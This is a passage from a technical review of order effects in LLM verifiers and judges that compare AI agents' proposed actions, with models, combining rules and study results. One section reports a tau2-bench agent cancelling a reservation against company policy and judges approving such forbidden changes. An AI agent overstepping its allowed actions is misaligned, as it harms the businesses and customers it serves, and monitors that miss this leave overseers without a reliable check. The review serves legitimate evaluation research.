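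Suppose every pair in the invented test had the same difference in quality. The accuracies of 85% when the better action is first and 65% when it is second would then correspond to log-odds of 1.73 and 0.62 for the better action. Half their sum, 1.18, is the quality difference, and half their difference, 0.56, is δ, which means the verifier would choose the first of two equally good actions 64% of the time. If the quality difference were 3 and δ stayed the same, the verifier would choose the better action 97% of the time when it is first and 92% when it is second. The first-slot share would be only 53%, so the same bias looks much smaller on a test made of easy pairs.

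Ai and colleagues use a version of the model that allows ties. Writing v for exp(R), it gives

P(first wins) = v₁e^δ / (v₁e^δ + v₂ + ν√(v₁v₂e^δ))

P(tie) = ν√(v₁v₂e^δ) / (v₁e^δ + v₂ + ν√(v₁v₂e^δ))

where a larger ν makes ties more common. They fit it to judgments of where an advertisement should appear in a chat answer. There are only four possible positions and each recurs in many pairs, so the data can determine their values. An agent's candidate actions are usually different at every step, so a developer would need the same pair in both orders.

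Zhang and colleagues estimate a similar order term for each model and a separate quality difference for each pair. Their estimates imply that, given two equally good summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 would pick the second about 110 times as often as the first. The ratio is about 3 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

DeepSeek seems to have a small preference for the second slot. It chose that slot in both orders for 68 pairs and the first slot in both orders for 38. If it had no preference, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.005 under a sign test. That figure is probably too low, because several pairs may come from the same source article. The paper describes DeepSeek as effectively unaffected by position because the uncertainty interval for its order term includes zero, but the counts don't establish that.

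Some verifiers return a score gap instead of a winner. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding agents, use two formulas for this case. Let s(A, B) be the advantage of the agent shown second over the agent shown first, with agent A shown first. Then

effect = (s(A, B) − s(B, A)) / 2

residual = (s(A, B) + s(B, A)) / 2

The effect is the part of the gap that stays with the agents when they swap slots, and the residual is the part that stays with the slots. The effect is positive if B is better. If every win counts as 1 or −1 and there are no ties, the average residual over a set of pairs is (d − c) / N. In the invented test, this average is −0.20, and the minus sign means that the first slot has an advantage.

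The formulas can detect an order effect even when no verdict flips. Suppose a verifier scores the two payments in the card example. With X first, X gets 9 and Y gets 3. With Y first, Y gets 5 and X gets 8. X wins both times, but its lead falls from 6 points to 3. The effect, which is X's average lead, is 4.5 points, and the residual is 1.5 points in favor of whichever action comes first. If the harness replaces the actor's action, Y, only when X leads by at least 4 points, it makes the replacement only when X comes first.

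Podivilov and colleagues compared whole runs by two coding agents on five qualities, such as the final result and the use of tools. When the agents were Claude Opus 4.7 and the weaker Haiku 4.5, the effects ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 in favor of Opus, and no residual was larger than 0.03. They also compared GLM-5.1 with itself, and the largest residual was 0.04, for following instructions, where the effect was only 0.02. The order made little difference when one agent was much better, but its influence could exceed the measured difference between two similar agents.

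Podivilov and colleagues acknowledge that small residuals don't rule out position bias. The residuals describe whole agents, so a shift toward the first slot on some tasks can cancel a shift toward the second on others, just as a 50% first-slot share can hide flips. Their judge also read a separate review of each run before comparing the runs. They expect this to reduce the effect of order, but they give no result without the reviews. To check single actions, a developer would need the residual for each pair as well as the average.

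### What makes order effects larger or smaller

Shi and colleagues studied several possible causes using more than 100,000 judgments. They measured which slot a model favored with a "preference fairness" score, calculated from the number of inconsistent pairs that favored each slot and from each slot's share of all inconsistent pairs. In the notation used here, the calculation before scaling is

d × d / (c + d) − c × c / (c + d) = d − c

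Scaling the result to run from −1 to 1 gives (d − c) / N, the same quantity as the average residual. This score and order consistency can be used together to estimate the share of pairs that went to each slot. The table shows these shares for five of the models.

| Judge | MT-Bench, first slot | MT-Bench, second slot | DevBench, first slot | DevBench, second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 18% | 13% | 11% |
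| GPT-4 | 8% | 10% | 15% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 6% | 16% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 9% | 1% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12% | 31% | 1% | 76% |

The MT-Bench figures include pairs with a tie in one order. On DevBench, the models had to choose a winner.

GPT-4's order consistency was almost the same on the two benchmarks, 82% and 83%. But its inconsistent verdicts split almost evenly between the two slots on MT-Bench and strongly favored the first slot on DevBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's inconsistent verdicts were also balanced on MT-Bench but favored the second slot on DevBench. Slot preference can also vary between categories of one benchmark. On MT-Bench, o1-mini favored the first slot for coding, information extraction and mathematics, but showed almost no preference for reasoning, role-play and writing.

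Models were also more consistent across orders when one answer was much better than the other. This association was strong, and the noise model predicts it. In one MT-Bench question about a cubic equation, both answers were wrong, and nine of the twelve models gave inconsistent verdicts when the answers were swapped. A verifier could have the same difficulty when an actor proposes two bad actions.

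Part of the association between a judge's consistency and the difference in quality between answers comes from how the researchers measured quality. They estimated the difference from the judge's own win rates and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win for each side, so inconsistency pulls the estimate toward zero. If a judge is consistent on only 40% of pairs, its estimated win rate can't be more than 20 points from 50%, however different the answers really are. A stronger test would measure quality independently of the judge, for example with an outcome check.

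The length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt had little relation to order consistency. This is somewhat reassuring for agents, whose histories can be long. But the finding may not extend to agent histories, which may be much longer than MT-Bench prompts and, unlike chat prompts, contain tool outputs.

### Why no single figure transfers

Newer models still show order effects, and the size varies greatly between studies.

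| Study | Verifier | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | GPT-4o | Explanations of card recommendations | 66% flips, all to the first slot |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summaries | 794 flips to the second slot, 1 to the first |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Summaries | 273 flips to the second slot, 27 to the first |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Summaries | 68 flips to the second slot, 38 to the first |
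| Ai and colleagues | Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Answers with an advertisement in different places | 31% inconsistent on average, 24% for the most consistent model |
| Bao and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Evidence for scientific claims | 97% accuracy in one order, 82% in the other |
| Podivilov and colleagues | A language model with prior reviews | Runs by coding agents | Average residuals of 0.04 or less |

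These results can't be used to rank the models, because the studies used different pairs. In Ai and colleagues' test, the two versions in each pair contain the same answer and advertise the same product, and differ mainly in where the advertisement appears, so many pairs are probably close to a tie. Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 differ much more in ability as coding agents, and the researchers who compared them widened the gap by turning off Haiku's extended reasoning.

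The studies also measure different things. Ai and colleagues include half-ties among their inconsistent pairs, Gupta's judge never returned a tie, and Podivilov and colleagues average score gaps across tasks. Even on the same summaries with the same prompt, Zhang and colleagues found a large difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Always giving the second slot a bonus might help with GPT-4o on Gupta's explanations, but would worsen GPT-4o-mini's bias on the summaries.

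None of these studies tested a verifier on single actions before the actions ran, so a developer has to measure order effects with the verifier's own prompt and pairs of actions that the actor actually proposes. The developer has to repeat the measurement when the verifier's model or prompt changes, and also when the actor changes, because a new actor's proposals may be closer in quality or differ in other ways.

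## Combining judgements from both orders

When a verifier judges a pair of actions in both orders, the harness must combine two verdicts into one decision. The choice is easy if both verdicts favor the same action, so the combining rules differ mainly in how they handle a flip, where the verdicts favor different actions. The invented test of 100 pairs shows the drawbacks of each rule. The verifier picked the better action in both orders for 60 pairs, the worse action in both orders for 10, the first slot both times for 25 and the second slot both times for 5.

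### Ties and coin tosses

The cheapest rule is to judge each pair once, in a random order, which gives an average accuracy of 75% in the invented test.

Zheng and colleagues' rule is to judge each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes with the order. This leaves 70 pairs with a verdict, of which 60 (86%) are correct. The accuracy is higher only because the rule leaves out the 30 pairs on which the order determined the verdict. A ranking of chat models can include ties, but a harness has to choose an action to run, so it needs another rule for those 30 pairs.

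When the two orders give different verdicts, the harness can toss a coin to choose between them. It then gets the 60 stable pairs right plus about 15 of the flips, which is 75% again. A single call in a random order also picks one of the two verdicts at random, so for any verifier it has the same expected accuracy with half as many calls.

The second call identifies the unstable pairs. The harness can send those 30 pairs to a stronger verifier or a person. If the stronger verifier is right on 80% of them, the total rises to 84 correct choices with 30 extra calls. A developer would have to test the stronger verifier on pairs that flipped, because its accuracy on ordinary pairs may be higher. A third call to the same verifier helps less. If the verifier always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the third call repeats one of the first two verdicts, and the majority depends on which order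 the program reused.

### Requiring two wins before replacing an action

If the actor has already proposed an action, the harness can keep it unless the alternative wins in both orders, as in Dai and Huang's check. The proposed action then stands when the verdict changes with the order.

If the rates in the invented test are the same whether the actor's action or the alternative is better, the harness accepts 60% of the good alternatives and 10% of the bad ones. With a single call in a random order, it would accept 75% and 25% respectively.

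In the earlier example, an actor proposed 200 actions, 180 of them right, and each alternative was right only when the proposal was wrong. A single call fixes 15 wrong actions and spoils 45 right ones, leaving 150 right. Requiring the alternative to win in both orders fixes 12 and spoils 18, leaving 174. That avoids most of the loss, but running every proposal unchecked would still be better, since it leaves 180 right. Vasudev and colleagues' inequality implies that the actor's error rate must exceed 25% for replacement to help with a single call, or 14% with two required wins.

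The rule usually needs only one call, because the harness can stop as soon as the actor's action wins once. With this actor and a random first order, the average is 1.3 calls per proposal. It falls to 1.2 if the first call puts the actor's action in the first slot, which this verifier favors, because the action then wins that call more often. The final decisions stay the same as long as the verifier's replies are stable.

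### Averaging the margins

The rules so far use only which action won. If the verifier returns scores or probabilities, the program can average them over the two orders and choose the action with the higher average. In the card example, suppose action X scores 9 against 4 when it comes first and 6 against 7 when it comes second. The verdict changes with the order, but X leads by 2 points on average, so the program chooses X.

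Averaging leaves the 70 stable pairs unchanged and settles each flip in favour of the verdict with the larger margin. The counts alone don't determine how many flips it settles correctly, so accuracy on the invented test could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It would be 75% if the margins carried no information.

| Rule | Calls per pair | Pairs decided | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | 100 | 75 on average |
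| Both orders, flip counts as a tie | 2 | 70 | 60 |
| Both orders, coin toss on a flip | 2 | 100 | 75 on average |
| Two wins needed to replace the actor's action | 1 or 2 | 100 | 75 if the actor is right half the time, 87 if it is right 90% of the time |
| Average of the margins | 2 | 100 | 60 to 90 |

The noise model shows why averaging can do better than a coin toss. The better action's measured lead is d + p + e₁ when it comes first and d − p + e₂ when it comes second, where p is the slot effect and e₁ and e₂ are the errors. The average lead is

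d + (e₁ + e₂) / 2

Averaging the judgements from both orders cancels the slot effect, p. If the two judgements have independent errors, each with standard deviation t, the error in their average has standard deviation t/√2. With a true difference between the actions of d = 0.5 and t = 0.8, the average favors the better action with probability Φ(0.88), or 81%, whatever the value of p.

| Slot effect | One random order, or a coin toss | Flip as tie: pairs decided | Flip as tie: accuracy on those pairs | Average of the margins |
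|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 73% | 61% | 88% | 81% |
| p = 0.6 | 68% | 46% | 90% | 81% |
| p = 1 | 62% | 28% | 92% | 81% |

In the row with no slot effect, the whole gain from 73% to 81% comes from taking two readings instead of one. In the other rows, part of the gain comes from reversing the order. If the program averaged two readings taken in the same randomly chosen order, accuracy at p = 0.6 would be only 70%. A developer who can make two calls should therefore use the second for the reversed order.

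### When the slot effect does not cancel

Averaging the two orders cancels the order effect only if coming first helps both actions equally. Suppose coming first shifts the judgement by 0.2 towards the better action but by 1.0 towards the worse one, perhaps because the worse action is a long script that looks more thorough when read first. The better action's average lead then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and accuracy from 81% to 57%.

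The upper limit of a scale has a similar effect. If two actions deserve 9 and 8 out of 10, and the verifier adds 2 points to whichever comes first, the better action should lead by 3 points when first and trail by 1 when second, for an average lead of 1. But the verifier can't give 11, so the better action leads by only 2 when first, and its average lead falls to 0.5. It still wins, but noise can more easily reverse the result.

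The verifier's errors may also be correlated across the two orders. If it wrongly treats a missing file as present, it probably does so whichever action it reads first. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging gives 76% accuracy instead of the 81% for independent errors, and with identical errors it gives 73%. Averaging still cancels the slot effect but removes less of the noise.

A slot effect that is additive in the log-odds isn't additive in the probability, so averaging probabilities across the two orders can give a different result from averaging log-odds. If X wins with probability 0.99 when first and 0.30 when second, the average probability is 0.65, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.87. The two methods always pick the same winner for a single pair, but they can disagree about whether X has passed a threshold of 0.8, or about which of several candidates has the highest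 total.

### Coin tosses among several verifiers

A coin toss can do more harm when several verifiers vote, because a random vote can outweigh a stable one. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses a knockout tournament to choose among eight candidate answers. In each match, five verifiers compare the same two answers, and the answer with more votes advances. The verifiers are the same model, each instructed to judge one aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge, in a particular way.

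Every verifier judges the match in both orders, and if its two verdicts disagree, the program assigns its vote to one of the answers at random. In the appendix, Guan and Du instead write that they discard such verdicts. The two rules are equivalent for a single verifier, because the program breaks ties at random anyway, but not for five. Suppose one verifier prefers X in both orders and the other four contradict themselves. If their verdicts are discarded, X wins the match. If their votes are assigned at random, X loses whenever at least three of the four go to the other answer, which happens 31% of the time. Discarding is the better rule if consistent verdicts are right more often than not.

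Guan and Du also found that, before any correction, the share of verdicts in which their verifiers chose the first answer ranged from 32% to 68%. If these shares cover both orders and few verdicts were "no preference", at least 36% of the votes at either extreme changed when the order was swapped.

The direction of the bias depended on which model wrote the answers. On HMMT problems, GPT-5 mini chose the first answer 35% of the time when comparing solutions by GPT-5.2, and 68% when comparing solutions by the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Judging each pair in both orders doesn't require knowing the direction of the bias, as adding a fixed bonus to one slot would.

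The full method performed best in 14 of 15 combinations of answering model and benchmark. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when GPT-5.2 was the answering model. In the chess task, the model had to complete an unfinished move with a legal square.

| How the verifiers judged | AIME | HMMT | Chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or rejected each answer separately, by aspect | 78.0 | 36.6 | 62.0 |
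| Compared answers five times on general quality | 69.3 | 31.2 | 61.7 |
| Compared answers on five aspects | 82.7 | 39.8 | 70.0 |

Comparing answers by aspect did better than approving them separately by aspect, which supports comparison. But comparing them on general quality did worse than approving them separately by aspect in nine of the ten combinations where Guan and Du tested both. The verifiers' criteria seem to have mattered at least as much as whether they saw one answer or two. We also can't tell from these results whether the coin toss is a good rule, because both forms of comparison used it.

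For eight answers, the tournament takes 70 calls (seven matches × five verifiers × two orders), compared with 40 for separate approval. Each call is also longer because it contains two answers. Guan and Du estimate that the tournament can use up to about four times as many input tokens.

### Balancing slots among many candidates

Judging all 28 pairs of eight candidates in both orders takes 56 calls. Kwok and colleagues designed a tournament that needs fewer calls. It judges no pair twice and balances how often each candidate appears first and second. Kang and colleagues used it to choose terminal commands.

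1. The program arranges the N candidates in a random circle, and the verifier compares each with the next. Every candidate appears once in the first slot and once in the second.
2. The k candidates with the best average results in the circle become pivots.
3. The verifier compares every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. The program chooses the candidate with the best average over all its comparisons.

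Kwok and colleagues give the number of comparisons as

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

With eight candidates and four pivots, the formula gives 30, which is more than the 28 possible pairs. The formula is an upper limit because the program doesn't repeat pairs it already compared in the circle. Twenty-two pairs include at least one pivot, and the circle adds zero to three pairs of neighbors in which neither is a pivot. The total is therefore 22 to 25 calls, as Kang and colleagues report.

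Using pivots reduces the number of comparisons slightly for eight candidates and more for larger sets. With up to 20 finished runs per task, using five pivots selected a successful run on 66.3% of tasks and took 6,609 comparisons in total, while comparing all pairs selected one on 67.4% of tasks and took 13,111.

According to Kwok and colleagues, the circle cancels any systematic preference for one slot "in expectation". This is true on average over many random circles, but a harness draws only one for each decision. The preference may not cancel within that circle, because each candidate's two comparisons are against different opponents and the slot matters more against a close opponent than a weak one.

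In a random circle, two equally good candidates, P and Q, might each face one opponent of the same quality and one that is much worse. P comes first against its equal and second against the weak opponent, while Q has the reverse. In the Bradley–Terry model, with the order term of 0.56 from the invented test and a quality difference of 3 for the weak opponents, P's average chance of winning is 78% and Q's is 67%. P is therefore more likely to become a pivot even though each candidate has appeared once in each slot, and chance decides which of them the order bias favours.

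The order of candidates needs to be balanced separately in the pivot stage. In Kwok and colleagues' pseudocode, the non-pivot comes first in every pair with a pivot. If the program keeps that order in the prompt, a verifier that favors the first slot will systematically favor the candidates that did worse in the circle. Kang and colleagues remove this systematic advantage by choosing the order of each pair at random. But a candidate that meets four pivots still has a 12.5% chance of appearing in the same slot all four times, and only a 37.5% chance of appearing twice in each.

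A program can instead place each non-pivot first against exactly half of the pivots, without extra calls. This still balances each candidate's total, but each pair is judged in only one order. If the final choice is close, the harness could use one extra call to judge the two leading candidates again in reverse order, then average the margins.

### One request or two

A developer may want to save money by putting both orders in one request, which would include the history only once. The history is usually the longest part of the prompt, and in Kang and colleagues' study, half of the inputs to the trained pairwise verifier were longer than about 6,500 tokens. After the history, the prompt would contain the pair as A = X and B = Y, then the same pair with the labels swapped, and the verifier would return two verdicts.

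The two verdicts in such a reply are not independent, because the model generates the second with the first already in its context. It can recognize the same two actions and repeat its choice. A verifier that always did so would have an order consistency of 100% on the invented test, but its accuracy would still be 75% if the first layout was random.

The combined prompt doesn't fully balance the positions either. The actions appear in the sequence X, Y, Y, X, so X is always the first action the model reads. If being read first gives an action an advantage, X has that advantage in both verdicts.

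Separate requests avoid this, because neither prompt contains the verdict from the other order. They can run at the same time, so the harness doesn't have to wait longer. If the history comes before the two actions in the prompt, some model providers can also reuse their processing of the shared text.

Even separate requests don't give two independent pieces of evidence, because the same model reads the same history and can make the same mistake twice. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, therefore use the pair, not the individual verdict, as the unit in their statistics. The choice of unit matters most when a verifier always picks the same action in both orders. Suppose such a verifier is right on 75 of 100 pairs. Treating its 200 verdicts as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points, but the correct interval for 100 pairs is about ±8.5 points.

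### Reporting order-sensitive pairs separately

Wang and colleagues also show how to report flips when ranking models. They had four models write research proposals for 200 small sets of papers, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the proposals in both orders. Of the 1,200 pairs, 950 had the same winner both times. The researchers ranked the models on those pairs alone and reported the other 250 separately, because they thought averaging the two orders would hide which comparisons the verifier could not settle.

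The 250 pairs include both flips and ties, even pairs that the verifier called a tie both times, so a developer using the protocol for agent actions should still count ties and flips separately.

Leaving out unstable pairs makes close contests look more one-sided. The 200 comparisons between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 included 72 unstable pairs. GPT-5.2 won 90 of the remaining 128, or 70%, but its score is 63% if each unstable pair counts as half a win. Against the much weaker DeepSeek-V3.2, only 16 pairs were unstable, and GPT-5.2's score is 98% without them and 94% if they count as half-wins.

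The ranking stayed the same when Wang and colleagues counted all 250 pairs as ties. When they assigned those pairs in the least favorable way, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed above the other two models, but the order within the top two and within the bottom two could change. A developer choosing between two verifier prompts or two actors can run the same check. If the winner depends on how the unstable pairs are assigned, the test doesn't show which is better.

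### Training on swapped pairs

Another approach is to train the verifier to have a smaller slot effect. JudgeLM (2023), an early example, was trained on pairs of answers whose order was randomly swapped, with the target scores swapped to match. The swaps removed any tendency for the better answer to come first, so the training data gave the model no reason to favour the first slot.

Kang and colleagues balanced their training data differently, by randomly discarding examples from whichever slot had more wins in GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons of terminal commands. This left 56,274 wins for A, 56,274 for B and 5,083 ties, so the verifier could no longer do well by favoring one letter. But the totals can be equal without each pair appearing in both orders, so this balancing doesn't directly train the verifier to keep its choice when the order changes.

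Equal totals also don't remove the teacher's order effects. If GPT-5.6 Sol chose A on a close pair only because that action came first, the example teaches the smaller model to do the same. Adding a copy with the actions and the verdict letter swapped stops the pair from teaching a preference for the first position, although the verdict may still name the worse action. If the target includes written reasoning, the program has to swap the letters there too, or the explanation will contradict the verdict.

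Neither method guarantees that a verifier will be free of order effects on new pairs. If a test after training finds few flips, and these favour each slot equally often, a single call in a random order may be enough for routine choices. The harness can then save the second call for cases where it would replace an action or where the action is hard to undo.

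## What agreement between the two orders says about correctness

Flips are easier to count than errors, and frequent flips limit how accurate a verifier can be. But a verifier that rarely flips can still be inaccurate, because it can make the same mistake in both orders.

### The limits that consistency puts on accuracy

Suppose one action in every pair is better and the verifier must name a winner. Let a and b be the shares of pairs that it gets right and wrong in both orders, so that order consistency is C = a + b. On a flip, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, whichever slot the verifier favors. Flips therefore add half their share to the order-averaged accuracy:

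accuracy = a + (1 − C) / 2

Since a can be anything from 0 to C,

(1 − C) / 2 ≤ accuracy ≤ (1 + C) / 2

| Order consistency | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 15% | 85% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Consistency was 70% in the invented test of 100 pairs. Accuracy was 75%, because 60 of the 70 consistent pairs were right. It would have been 85% if all 70 had been right and 15% if all had been wrong. At 100% consistency, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

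Low consistency is much more informative. GPT-4o flipped on 66% of Gupta's pairs of explanations, so averaged over both orders, its accuracy could not have exceeded 67%, whatever the correct answers were. A developer can reject such a verifier without labeling any pairs. The same inequality implies that a verifier with an order-averaged accuracy of 90% must have a consistency of at least 80%.

Allowing ties widens the range of accuracy possible at a given level of consistency. If a tie counts as half right, a verifier that picks the better action in one order and declares a tie in the other scores three quarters of a point for that inconsistent pair. The upper limit on accuracy therefore rises to (3 + C) / 4. The eight judges that Ai and colleagues tested were inconsistent on 31% of pairs on average, which would cap accuracy at about 84% with forced choices and about 92% with ties.

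### When agreement makes a verdict more trustworthy

A harness usually has to decide about one pair. If both orders favor action X, the relevant figure is the share of consistent verdicts that are right, s = a / C. Rearranging the formula for accuracy gives

s = 1/2 + (accuracy − 1/2) / C

For the invented test, this gives the same 86% as counting the stable pairs directly. If a verifier is more than 50% accurate and sometimes flips, its consistent verdicts are right more often than its verdicts overall.

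The size of this gain depends on how the errors in the two orders are related. If they are independent and each order is right with probability r, both are right with probability r² and both are wrong with probability (1 − r)². Agreeing verdicts are then right with probability

s = r² / (r² + (1 − r)²)

With r = 0.7, this is 0.49 / 0.58, or 84%.

Now suppose a verifier always prefers the longer action, and the longer action is better in 70% of pairs. This verifier is also right 70% of the time in each order, but it always picks the same action in both orders, so its agreeing verdicts are still right only 70% of the time. Reversing the order adds no information because it doesn't change which action is longer. The same is true if the verifier prefers a confident tone.

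The next table compares four verifiers that are all right 70% of the time.

| How the errors in the two orders are related | Order consistency | Agreeing verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier is never wrong in both orders | 40% | 100% |
| Errors are independent | 58% | 84% |
| It judges half the pairs by length and has independent errors on the rest | 79% | 75% |
| It judges every pair by length | 100% | 70% |

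Among equally accurate verifiers, agreement is therefore worth least for the most consistent one.

A developer with labeled pairs can check how much the verifier's errors in the two orders overlap. In the invented test, the verifier was wrong on 15% of pairs in one order and 35% in the other. If those errors were independent, it would have been wrong in both orders on about 5 of the 100 pairs, but it was wrong in both on 10. As a result, its agreeing verdicts were right 86% of the time, compared with 91% if the errors had been independent.

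Differences in difficulty have a similar effect, even without a preference for length. If r is 0.9 on half the pairs and 0.5 on the other half, the average is still 70%, but agreeing verdicts are right only 80% of the time overall and 50% of the time on the difficult half.

When the worse action looks better, agreement between the two orders can be a sign that the verdict is wrong. If the verifier is right only 30% of the time in each order on such pairs, and its errors in the two orders are independent, agreeing verdicts are right 16% of the time. A harness that acts only on unanimous verdicts, as in Dai and Huang's check, would still act on the 84% that are wrong.

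Even different models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined how three LLM judges ruled on 84 items that another judge, Decider Choice, had confidently gotten wrong. The three judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Wrong labels could explain some of this, but probably not on the medical items, where the physicians had been unanimous about 11 of the 12 sampled errors. If separate models share so many errors, two calls to the same model probably share more.

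### Biases that remain after reversing the order

Soumik measured several biases of this kind in *Judging the Judges*, the comparison of bias remedies, which shares its title with the study by Shi and colleagues. For each of 50 questions, a model wrote the same content twice, once with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points and once as plain prose. Five judges compared the two versions in both orders, and the correct verdict was a tie because the content was the same.

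The style-bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the prose version, so 0 means no preference and 1 means markdown always wins. A similar score measures the preference for an answer lengthened only with filler.

| Judge | Style bias, averaged over both orders | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
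| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Soumik measured position bias by showing each judge two identical answers, and it was at most 0.04. A developer who tested only for position bias would have found almost nothing wrong with any of these judges.

Judging in both orders and counting disagreements as ties changed the style bias by no more than 0.06. Telling the judge to reason step by step before its verdict helped more, lowering the bias score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of the bias remained.

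Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions for 30 of the pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o picked it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is only two people, who agreed with each other on only about half the pairs, but the gap is large for the two Gemini models and Claude.

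These judges could get a low position-bias score and still change their verdicts often when the order was swapped. The score comes from identical answers, where a judge can easily declare a tie, and preferences for opposite slots cancel out. On 400 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, counting disagreements between the two orders as ties raised the share of ties by 8 to 17 percentage points, depending on the judge, so at least that share of verdicts must have changed with the order.

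The length results also show that a preference for longer answers can look like good judgment. In 25 further pairs, one answer was complete and the other was a copy with the end cut off. The judges preferred the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, but a program that always picked the longer answer would have scored 100%. If the better action in a developer's test set is usually the longer one, high accuracy and high consistency together can't rule out a preference for length.

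### A stable judge that approved forbidden actions

Repeat stability has the same weakness as order consistency. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested an absolute judge on 2,160 airline and retail conversations from tau2-bench, a later version of τ-Bench. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the record of each conversation in two separate calls and decided each time whether the agent had succeeded. It gave the same verdict both times for 98.2% of the conversations.

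However, the judge agreed with the benchmark's outcome check, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2% of conversations. Im's counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of all conversations. At that rate, two random verdicts would agree 92% of the time, so most of the stability came from approving nearly everything. A program that approved every conversation would have a repeat stability of 100% and agree with the outcome check 53% of the time.

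The outcome check can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. With the sample weighted to represent the full set, the outcome check matched their labels of task success 82% of the time and the judge did so 58% of the time.

In 11 of the labeled conversations, the agent changed the database when the company's policy required it not to. In one, the agent canceled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11 in the main test and 10 when it received the full records.

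Im also tried stronger models and added the policy to the prompt. The table gives the results with full records for these 11 conversations and for 55 in which the agent did everything right.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Correct conversations failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
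| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule, no model | 0 | 2 |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also rejected most of the good work. The simple rule checks whether the agent changed the database and whether the task called for a change. It needs part of the benchmark's answer key, and it can't detect when a permitted change has the wrong content. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which the annotators faulted the agent's decision to change or not change the data.

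The 98.2% comes from a judge that saw one conversation at a time, so it doesn't measure order consistency and can't show how often a pairwise verifier would change its choice when the order is reversed. But the finding that a model can reliably repeat a mistake also applies to comparisons. A verifier can make the same mistake in both orders because the polite ending or the overlooked rule is in the prompt each time.

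### The case for judging verifiers by their consistency

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, are much more optimistic about consistency. They argue that human labels are expensive and often unreliable, and they propose SAGE, a test that doesn't need them.

SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts, and it can declare ties. In the easy version, six models of different strength wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which is closer to a harness choosing among several proposals from one actor.

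The test has two measures:

- **Intra-pair instability** is the share of the 15 pairs on which the two orders disagree. It equals 1 minus order consistency, with a tie in only one order counted as a disagreement.
- **Weak total order violation** is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

The violation score can detect contradictions that instability misses. Suppose a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, in both orders each time. No verdict changes with the order, so instability is zero, but the preferences are not *transitive*, so no ranking fits them. Reversing any one of the three preferences would make a ranking possible. This requires changing two verdicts, one for each order, so the violation score is 2.

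Feng and colleagues point out that the violation score also gives a minimum number of errors. If the correct verdicts form a ranking, and at least seven of a judge's verdicts would have to change to form one, then the judge made at least seven errors. On the hard questions, GPT-5-Chat averaged 6.7 violations out of 30, so at least 22% of its verdicts were wrong. This argument is sound, but it doesn't give a maximum, because a judge that ranked the six answers by length would get a perfect score of zero on both measures however many of its verdicts were wrong.

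Their evidence that consistency tracks accuracy comes from thirteen judge models, which they ranked by each measure and by error rate on two sets of labeled answers. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

| Labeled answers | Correlation of errors with instability | Correlation of errors with ranking violations |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, misleading pairs | 0.80 | 0.79 |
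| RewardBench2 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The LLMBar result is more impressive because its pairs are designed to mislead. If consistent judges mostly picked the output that only looked better, the correlation should have been weak or negative.

However, the two columns provide nearly the same evidence, so testing for transitivity added little to what the order reversals had already shown. Every inconsistent pair needs at least one changed verdict to fit a ranking, so the violation score must be at least 15 times the instability. This minimum accounts for 89% to 99% of the average violation score for all thirteen judges, on both the easy and the hard questions.

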